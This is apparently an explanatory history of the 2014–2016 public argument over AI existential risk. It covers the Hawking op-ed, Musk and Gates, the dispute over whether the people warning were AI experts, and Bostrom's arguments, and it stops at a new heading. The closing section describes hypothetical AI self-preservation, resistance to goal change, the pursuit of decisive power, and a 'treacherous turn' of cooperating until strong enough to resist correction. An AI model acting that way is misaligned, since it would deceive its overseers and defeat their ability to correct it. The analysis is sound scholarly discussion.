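# How the public argument over AI risk changed between 2014 and 2016

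## The state of the argument in early 2014, and how controversies are studied

Between spring 2014 and the end of 2016, the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity became a subject of public argument. Until then, a few small institutes and some philosophers and programmers had discussed it, largely among themselves. By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported the claim many times, a Washington think tank had given a mocking award to the people who made it, and the White House had discussed it in a report on AI. Physicists, entrepreneurs, AI researchers and critics of the technology industry disagreed over whether the danger was real, how far off it was, who was qualified to judge it, and whether talking about it did more harm than good.

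### AI before spring 2014

In early 2014 an AI program typically did one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, its Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and phones could turn speech into text with tolerable accuracy. The recent excitement came from deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers between input and output. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto used it to win the main annual contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. In December 2013 DeepMind, a London start-up, presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It beat an expert human player at three of the seven games it tried. Google bought the company a month later. Still, no program could beat a top professional at the board game Go without a handicap, write a coherent page on a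 subject the user chose, or keep up an open-ended conversation for long.

Very few people worked full time on what later AI systems might do to humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had existed since 2000, for most of that time under another name, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had existed since 2012. A fourth group, the Future of Life Institute, was just starting in the Boston area. Together they probably employed a few dozen people, some of whom worked on other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

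People worried about AI long before 2014. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 told the public to expect machines eventually to "take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine too fast for them to interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human would design still cleverer ones. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and proposed that researchers abandon some lines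 of work. Vold and Harris note that for most of this time academics wrote little on the subject, while Hollywood made many films about it. A newspaper reader in 2014 was therefore more likely to know the idea from *The Terminator* than from Good's work.

### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most scholars of the subject accept something like the second half of that definition rather than confining the term to extinction. Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from other global catastrophes by scope (how many people suffer) and severity (how badly). An existential catastrophe affects all or nearly all future generations, and it either kills people or permanently and drastically worsens their lives. A large pandemic can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, because the survivors' descendants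 recover. Extinction could come directly, for example from a burst of gamma rays that sterilised the planet, or indirectly, for example from a nuclear war that left the survivors without the means to live. Vold and Harris think that AI is even less likely to cause extinction directly than indirectly.

Human-level AI is AI that can do most human work at least as well as a typical person. Expert surveys use slightly different definitions, so their predicted dates are not always comparable. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a much higher standard, so a person can without contradiction expect human-level AI within decades but doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive.

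An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, would take the world from one to the other. Good's argument for it starts with a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine would be better at it than its makers were. Since they managed to build something cleverer than themselves, it should be able to do the same, and so should each successor. Later writers thought a less capable machine could start the process. Bostrom holds that a much more modest "seed AI" would be enough, as long as it could improve its own design.

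People sympathetic to the argument had pointed out gaps in it before 2014. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers listed several: each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last, the builders might give the system no motive to improve itself, or the computing resources might run out. Whether an AI system would seek to improve itself depends on claims about machine goals (the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence) that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought to a wide audience later in 2014.

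Vold and Harris also concede that arguments about existential catastrophe have to be theoretical, because none has ever happened to humanity. Nobody can check a stated probability of one against a record. Both those who gave the warnings and those who dismissed them were arguing without the kind of evidence that usually settles a technical question.

### Four ways to study a controversy

Sociologists and historians have long studied disputes of this sort, including those over nuclear power, food additives and cancer drugs. The chapter *Controversies involving science and technology* (1987) gives a practical reason for studying them, which is that many of the ways science affects the rest of society are hard to observe, but controversies make them visible and leave a mostly public record. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, sorted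 this research into four approaches and applied each to the long dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay.

A positivist analyst starts from what the leading scientists say. If they say that fluoridation is safe and effective, the analyst treats the scientific question as closed and tries to explain why some citizens still oppose fluoridation. The usual explanations are alienation, demography and confusion. Martin and Richards call this a "sociology of error", because it gives social explanations only for the views of people in the wrong. This approach also turns the analyst into a supporter of orthodoxy, and if orthodoxy changes, somebody has to redo the study with a new set of dissenters.

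Scholars of group politics study the organisations in a controversy instead. From the early 1950s, for example, the United States Public Health Service and the American Dental Association backed fluoridation, while local citizens' groups opposed it with the help of a minority of scientists and dentists. These scholars ask what money, allies, status and votes each side could gather, and they treat scientific evidence as another resource. This approach works well while a controversy is active, but it leaves the science itself largely unexamined.

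Constructivists, by contrast, examine the science itself. The main evidence for fluoridation came from trials that compared children's teeth in towns with and without fluoride in the water. A few scientists criticized the design of those trials. Constructivists ask why these criticisms had so little influence, and answer that it was partly because supporters of fluoridation held the key posts at dental journals and professional bodies.

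The social structural approach focuses on lasting arrangements of power, such as class, the state and the professions. On this account, fluoridation suited the leaders of dentistry because it was a "scientific" measure that left alone the makers of sugary food, who were partly responsible for tooth decay and too powerful to challenge comfortably.

| Approach | Where the analyst looks | Why a controversy ends | Which side the study tends to help |
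|---|---|---|---|
| Positivist | Inside science, with outside pressures as interference | One side has better knowledge | The scientific orthodoxy |
| Group politics | Outside science | One side has more political, economic or social resources | No clear pattern |
| Constructivist | Inside science | One side is more persuasive or better connected among scientists | Critics of orthodoxy, though the analysts deny it |
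| Social structural | Outside science | A dominant social structure prevails | Depends on the structures chosen |

Martin and Richards regard these approaches as ideal types and recommend combining them, which seems right for AI risk as well. The positivist approach can explain very little on its own here, because in 2014 there was no settled science about machines that nobody had built. AI researchers were the authorities on the programs they had built, but whether their authority extended to such machines was one of the points in dispute. The group politics approach suits a field of institutes, companies and think tanks. The structural approach is useful for asking who gains when the public worries about one AI danger and not another.

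### Symmetry and boundary work

The constructivists' central rule is symmetry, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976. It requires the analyst to explain both sides' beliefs with the same kinds of causes, whichever side proves right. An analyst who says that the staff of a small institute warned about AI because their salaries depended on it must also ask what researchers at AI companies stood to lose from a public scare. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) describes symmetry as a rule of method, under which the analyst sets truth and falsity aside during the study. Following the rule does not commit anyone to the view that there is no truth of the matter.

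Researchers who try to stay neutral in a controversy can still be seen as taking a side, as Pam Scott found when she studied a new animal health laboratory in Australia. In 1981 farmers learned that the laboratory had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. They objected because an outbreak would have closed the country's export markets for meat and livestock. The laboratory's backers called them irrational and emotional. Scott had no stake in the matter and meant to stay neutral. She showed that the backers' own decisions also rested on values and political motives, and both sides concluded that she sided with the farmers. One backer called a paper of hers a "mischievous beat-up". Brian Martin had a similar experience with fluoridation, where several opponents plied him with articles and contacts and no supporter did.

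The side with more scientific authority has more to lose when its beliefs are explained by social causes. For AI risk in 2014, a description that treats both sides alike therefore probably favours the people giving the warnings. Scientific authority lay with the researchers who built AI, and many of the best-known warnings came from outside that group, so equal treatment gives the outsiders some standing they lacked at the time.

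People in a controversy also argue over who counts as an outsider. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary work for how scientists separate science from other activities, and his cases included Victorian scientists distinguishing science from religion. In a public controversy, boundary work means arguing over who counts as an expert, and therefore who may speak. The laboratory's backers did this when they called the farmers unscientific. Galanos also does it in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* by remarking that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. That remark may be true, and it affects how much weight their word deserves, but it doesn't address their arguments.

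Framing, which also recurs throughout these disputes, means presenting a matter so that one comparison or aspect stands out. Comparing advanced AI to a demon draws attention to control, and comparing worry about AI to a religion draws attention to the psychology of the worriers, before anyone has given a reason for either.

### How controversies end

Closure is the end of a controversy, whether by evidence, agreement, authority or loss of interest. *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects essays on how closure happens and examines four cases at length: the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. In all four, questions of fact were mixed with ethical, economic and political interests.

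*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú 2005) compares lists by two of the contributors, Ernan McMullin and Tom Beauchamp, of the ways a controversy can end. McMullin distinguishes three. Scientists may resolve a dispute by evidence and argument. Something from outside science, such as a new law, may end it. Or the participants may abandon it, often because they have died. McMullin uses the word "closure" only for the second of these, while most other writers use it for all of them. Beauchamp distinguishes five. A dispute may end through a sound argument, through a consensus that the results are good enough although no argument is decisive, through a procedure fixed beforehand, through a negotiated settlement that suits the parties, or by natural death as researchers move to newer problems.

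Beauchamp's chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), warns that the ordinary word "closure" does not distinguish the final resolution of a dispute from an ending that stops short of the truth. Vallverdú's main case, the sweetener saccharin, illustrates this. European governments that had banned it allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and prohibited it in between. The bans followed the sugar supply more closely than they followed toxicologists' findings.

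A controversy that people have stopped arguing about may well still be unsettled. If nobody in 2026 repeats an objection that was common in 2015, somebody may have refuted it, or the people who made it may have moved on to other work.

### From description to verdict

Martin and Richards point out that the symmetry rule bars the analyst from judging at all. A strict constructivist would explain why each side in 2015 believed what it did, without saying who was right. But more than ten years of evidence have come in since then, and a reader in December 2026 can reasonably ask which objections held up.

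The solution is to describe each dispute before judging it. The description should treat both sides the same way, covering what they said, what evidence they had, what they stood to gain or lose, and how they described each other. The judgement should then address the main objection as its proponent stated it. The exact wording matters because objections change during an argument. "This will never happen" turns into "this will not happen soon", and then into "this will not happen in the way you describe". Evidence against the first version does not refute the other two. Defenders of a warning tend to attack the boldest version, while sceptics under pressure tend to retreat to the one that is easiest to defend.

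An objection can be answered, vindicated, still disputed or abandoned. It is answered if later argument or evidence met it as stated, so that nobody who accepts that argument or evidence can still hold the objection in those words. It is vindicated if later events or evidence bore it out, which requires that it was definite enough that it could have been proved wrong. These two verdicts are considered first because they depend on evidence. If neither applies, the objection is still disputed if some informed people still make it and others reject it, and abandoned if its proponents have stopped making it although nobody refuted it. There is no separate verdict for an objection that an authority has overruled, and an objection with several parts may need several verdicts.

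For example, suppose an engineer warns in 2015 that a new footbridge will collapse in a high wind, and a councillor replies that no wind above 120 kilometres an hour will reach the valley within ten years. The objection is answered if a wind of 130 arrives in 2019, and vindicated if ten years pass with no wind above 120. If the councillor had said only that the valley was too sheltered for anyone to worry, the objection would be much harder to score. It would be still disputed if meteorologists were still arguing about how sheltered the valley is, and abandoned if the councillor retired and nobody took up the point or tested it.

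When an objection to a warning fails, there is one less reason to doubt the warning, but it still needs evidence of its own. Nor does a period without disaster show that the warning was wrong, if the conditions it describes have not yet arisen. Many of the objections to AI risk in these years concerned timing, expertise or the effects of alarm, and settling them would do little to settle whether AI could cause extinction. Dated forecasts will also be easier to judge than claims about how a superintelligence would behave, since nobody has built one.

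The councillor may also have had a good case in 2015. If fifty years of weather records showed no wind above 100, a sensible person would have agreed with him, and the later storm does not change that. Whether an objection was reasonable at the time is a separate question from whether it held up, but people who know the outcome tend to assume both have the same answer. A researcher who said in early 2014 that human-level AI was nowhere in sight was judging from programs that could play some Atari games well but could not write a coherent page.

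## Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, and the reply that they were not AI experts

### The op-ed about *Transcendence*

In April 2014 the film *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas, with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher whose mind is uploaded to a computer. That weekend the *Huffington Post* published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), a short article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Britain, *The Independent* ran a lightly edited version on 1 May, under a headline that began with Hawking's name. Tegmark probably organised the article, as he had "rallied" Hawking and the others, according to *Cosmic Quest* in *The Humanist*.

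The four authors warned that armies might use weapons that choose their own targets in the near term, and that AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" to the economy in the medium term. In the long term, they argued, machines could surpass human intelligence, because no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Such a machine could set off Good's intelligence explosion and might outsmart markets, researchers and political leaders, so its long-term effect would depend on whether anybody could control it. They complained that people were doing little to prepare. If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on. Yet they could name only four non-profit institutes that did serious research on the arrival of AI.

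The article gave no probability or date for superhuman AI and did not call for a halt to AI research. It ended with the question of what people could do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. The first step of its argument is solid, since brains are physical objects, but it doesn't establish when such a machine will exist. The third step is weak because the article did not explain why a machine that could outsmart people would work against them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered a reason that summer.

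The headlines were shorter and more frightening than the op-ed. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) quoted its closing sentence but left out the benefits. A blogger, Alex (2014), presented the argument as fear in *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*. The worst error was in The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'*. The op-ed had used those words about dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction, not about building them. The news agency UPI reported the line correctly in Haynes's *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*. But most of these headlines named only Hawking. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the four institutes in the op-ed, attributed the warning to Hawking on its website without mentioning his co-authors.

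Leaving out Russell mattered for what followed. He was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, so at least one of the people giving this first warning was an AI expert by any ordinary test. The Independent gave his credentials in its note on the authors but did not mention their ties to the institutes they praised. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to the Cambridge centre, according to CSER's own notice, *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, and Tegmark had just helped to found the Future of Life Institute.

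### Musk, Hawking again, and Gates

On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he answered a question about AI at a centenary conference of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports his answer at length. He said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI, and that he was coming to think regulators should keep watch on it, "maybe at the national and international level". He compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", as in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it.

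Musk hedged his remarks about policy, though not the one about demons, and the press soon dropped the hedges. Three days later Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had "called for an international regulatory framework". Musk also had interests on more than one side of the argument. He had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that wanted to build an artificial brain, and said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. A few months before the MIT event he had joined the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, as CSER noted when it posted his remarks.

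Hawking made his best-known statement about AI on 2 December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. That April, he and his co-authors had written that AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but the widely repeated December quote did not include that condition. The BBC also interviewed Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, as a less pessimistic voice. Carpenter thought the outcome would probably be good, but he expected full AI within a few decades and thought people might be "conceivably destroyed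 by it".

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, added his own warning on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* prints his whole answer. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought this would be good if people managed it well. He expected the machines to be intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Days earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risk, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

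In these remarks, Musk gave a guess and a comparison, and Gates gave his opinion and a rough timetable, but neither offered an argument. A critic who wanted one to refute had to go back to the op-ed or to Bostrom.

### "None of them are AI researchers"

On 29 January 2015 one critic, the Brown University computer scientist Michael Littman, did answer with an argument. He called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". According to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), he argued against runaway intelligence on the grounds that many problems connected with human intelligence are NP-complete. The time that every known method needs to solve such a problem exactly can grow explosively with the problem's size, so a computer twice as fast may manage only a slightly bigger problem. This is a fair reason to doubt that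 faster chips alone would produce runaway intelligence. But people get by on approximate answers to these problems, and a machine would need only better approximations to outdo them.

Other critics replied that the people giving the warnings were not AI experts. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted Gates, Hawking and Musk with "genuine A.I. researchers, people who grapple with making systems that work at all". Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, said that most people who asked how a superintelligent machine would keep its safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists". The technologist Ramez Naam, who had once briefed Gates at Microsoft, wrote in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a May 2015 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that none of the three men were AI researchers,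 as far as he knew.

This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, with the word "genuine" used to separate people who built AI systems from everybody else. Because the op-ed was treated as Hawking's alone, all the famous people who had voiced worry counted as outsiders. Erik Sofge, who wrote the Popular Science article, had chosen his researchers for their work on machine learning and deep learning. That choice was sensible for a question about the state of the technology, but less obviously right for one about machines that did not exist.

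Judging the op-ed's claims also required different kinds of knowledge. Three physicists, one of them a Nobel laureate, were well placed to judge whether physics allows a machine that computes better than a brain. Computer scientists were better placed to judge whether software could keep improving its own design. Counting the institutes that studied the danger took no special expertise. The reply that the speakers weren't AI experts was therefore a good reason to discount Hawking's views on how soon or how fast machines would improve, but not the op-ed's other claims.

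People who gave the warnings had their own view of who counted as an expert. In May 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that he saw little evidence that most AI researchers with opinions on the danger understood the technical work on it. Alexander considered AI risk a separate area of expertise, which many people who built AI systems lacked. Most specialists in it worked at the institutes.

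Both groups had something to lose. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades, meaning that funders cut research budgets when the promised machines failed to appear. A public scare was another kind of hype. Researchers who were worried risked their reputations by admitting it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he took superhuman AI seriously "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him in private that the field should take the matter seriously. Nobody can check these private remarks, but they are a reason not to assume that AI researchers who stayed silent were unworried.

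### Galanos and the "expanding expert"

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos took up the complaint about outsiders as a research question. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of public statements between 2014 and 2018 that presented AI as an existential threat, and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. It focuses on "expanding experts", which Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines as core scientists in one field who use the prestige they have earned there to speak for another. Earlier sociologists of expertise had mostly studied how scientists deal with lay people, while Galanos studied scientists who speak about fields other than their own, as when a cosmologist speaks about software.

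Galanos found that Hawking, Musk and others like them had shaped the public picture of AI, and that there was an "overall absence of experts in these debates". Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking and studying the links between the famous speakers and the new institutes. The finding about influence is plausible, and according to the thesis, proposals for regulating AI and robots in 2016 often cited Hawking. But a chronology shows only that the statements came first and that officials noticed them, not what officials would have written without the statements.

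The claim that experts were absent is too strong. Russell, an AI researcher, was involved from the first op-ed. Within days of Gates's answer, Popular Science published interviews with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning, which it had sought for a later print story. In November 2015, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long profile of Bostrom, quoted at least five AI researchers. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought it "ridiculous" to discuss such things so early. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago said he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

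McAllester had been discussing AI risk with colleagues well before Hawking, Musk and Gates issued their warnings. In 2009 Horvitz, then president of the main professional association of AI researchers, gathered a group at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. McAllester led the panel on long-term consequences. Most participants were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and feared raising a false alarm. Bart Selman, a co-organiser, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Most also concluded, however, that nobody could evaluate the dangers without more technical work.

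A weaker form of Galanos's claim fits the British press quite well. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich, a scholar of science communication, examined about 200 British newspaper articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found that Musk's name appeared more often from 2015 onwards, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. She writes that the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt "seems to have been a lone voice" when he said in January 2015 that even simple programs could be dangerous at scale. But the institutes had popularised the term "existential risk", so her search would have missed articles in which researchers discussed the danger in other words. Galanos's thesis makes a milder claim than the article, that "not so many" AI specialists took part. That is probably right, as specialists did join the debate but seldom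 made the headlines.

American policy soon came to favour technical experts. According to a later, critical commentary from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, Congress filled nearly every influential AI post with technologists in the late 2010s.

### Two lists of researchers

Naam and Alexander both cited individuals to try to settle what "real" AI researchers thought. Naam quoted four who were unworried. Alexander replied on 22 May 2015 by naming ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good, as counterexamples.

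| | Naam | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Living researchers | Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng | Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton, Andrew Davison |
| Rule for choosing them | None stated | Prestigious researchers with several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk, or both |
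| Example | Littman: predictions of computers "suddenly waking up" are unrealistic | McAllester: self-improving machines would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
| What the list refutes | AI researchers all share the alarm | No serious AI researcher shares it |

Alexander's longer list of ten people includes some who weren't afraid of AI. Researchers could qualify by expecting a "singularity", even if they didn't fear it. He used the term for the point at which self-improving machines far surpass human abilities. Moravec, a roboticist, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more clearly worried. He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

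Not all of the four people Naam cited had answered his question, either. Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think they were on the path to sentience. But the op-ed had not mentioned sentience, and a machine could presumably outsmart a financial market without it.

Each author had picked people for their opinions, so neither list can show what share of the field was worried. Only a survey can show that, and its result depends on who replies. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already used a survey the previous December. A list can still disprove a universal claim with a single name, so Alexander needed only Russell for that purpose.

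Alexander also denied that there were two camps. In his reading, sceptics and worriers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic or ban research. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was worth thinking about and preparing for. Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander was right that the two groups were closer than the headlines suggested, but he understated their differences a little. He conceded that they differed seriously over how soon to act, which is a large disagreement if machines might improve too quickly for anyone to catch up.

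One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars may go into astrophysics. Alexander answered that he would accept this argument from anyone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since doing both leaves nobody to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups could be unreliable, for different reasons. This is logically correct, but the same doubt applies equally to researchers who were not worried, since their careers also depended on the field, and it leaves newspaper readers with only the arguments to judge by.

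### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun since 2023

In 2015 Bengio was one of the most useful experts for sceptics to cite. Popular Science introduced him and its other interviewees by saying that if anyone knew "whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers". He told the magazine that researchers would be "baffled" if they could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future, and he complained elsewhere that alarming claims could do harm.

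In 2023 he publicly changed his mind. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team had won the 2012 image-recognition contest, left Google and began to warn that AI might threaten humanity. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI* quotes Hinton as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", a view he no longer held. On 30 May both men and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

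Hinton had shortened his estimate of the time left because AI had improved faster than he expected, but the basic argument was still Good's. Galanos offers a social explanation for Hinton's prominence. Neural network researchers had once avoided the label "AI", but they took it back and became the public face of AI. That may explain why reporters listened to Hinton, but not why he moved from calm to alarm, since he could have had the same public role while staying calm.

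LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took the opposite position, at least in tone. In 2023 he called the new pessimism "preposterously ridiculous", according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for the danger than there had been in 1950.

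The split has lasted. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* reports that Hinton sees a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years unless governments regulate it strongly, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by some thirty governments. Hawking died in 2018. Musk founded his own AI company in 2023, so critics can no longer say that he has nothing to do with the technology.

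Informed people still reject the warning. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), Niusha Shafiabady said yes, while Aaron Snoswell thought that any existential risk lay in human decisions rather than in the code. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggested that most were not concerned. But the sceptics now argue differently. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues) considers three common objections, none of them about who qualifies as an expert: that the subject distracts from present harms, that the real trouble is human weakness, and that people will have many chances to intervene.

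### Two verdicts

The objection that only outsiders worried about AI has been answered. Popular Science made the boldest version of it, writing that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". This was already false when it appeared, as the note about Russell in The Independent should have suggested, and after 2023 hardly anyone could repeat it. The mistake was understandable, because a reporter who called deep learning researchers in January 2015 would mostly have heard that superintelligence was very far off. Naam's narrower statement, that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, was true when he made it. Whether most researchers are worried is a separate question, and it is still disputed.

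The objection that fame is not evidence was right. It could have been wrong if, for instance, the famous speakers had known something that other people did not. Musk hinted that he did, writing that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety". But when Popular Science asked Vicarious, the company he had invested in to keep watch, it learned that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. In the quarrel of 2023, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun came to opposite conclusions although they had won the same prize for the same line of research, so nobody could use their prestige to decide which of them to believe. The Nobel Prize that Hinton received in 2024 for his work on neural networks is also good evidence that he understands them, but it does not make his 10 per cent estimate any more precise.

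## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the dispute over whether machines would have dangerous goals

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. It gave a reason to expect clever machines to work against people, which the April op-ed had not done. By mid-December a philosopher, a psychologist, a technology writer and two well-known AI researchers had argued in print that machines would have no dangerous goals, or no goals at all. Only the philosopher, John Searle, was reviewing the book. The others were mostly answering Musk, Hawking and the newspapers, so they often attacked claims that Bostrom had not made.

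### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had published the part of the argument about goals two years earlier, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He then argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence in this sense could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

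Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even counting sand, though many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see such a goal as pointless. His reply draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes an agent powerful. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build, although Bostrom adds that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

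Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate aims. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Each makes an agent more likely to achieve any of a wide range of final goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008 and called such aims "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it because failing to would cause trouble for their other plans. He also listed exceptions. An agent might agree to change its goal if that made others trust it in a bargain, and an agent among equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by grabbing resources.

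None of this would matter much if people could give a machine exactly the goal they meant, but Bostrom thinks that is very hard. In an extract from the book, printed as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal as written much better. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", according to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described a similar case in *The Value Loading Problem*. Programmers show an AI examples of happy, smiling people. The AI makes people smile for a while, then fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces once it is clever enough.

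The last part of the argument concerns power. Programmers can notice and fix a badly specified goal in a weak machine, but they could not do so if the machine had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to defeat any attempt to stop it. As a commentator for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, explains, even a minor error in such a machine's goal could have terrible results. Good behaviour in tests would not be much reassurance, because a machine that expected people to correct it would have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to resist. Bostrom calls this switch from cooperation to resistance the treacherous turn. It makes the argument hard to check, because it implies that a dangerous machine and a safe one may look the same until very late.

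### A machine that computes pi

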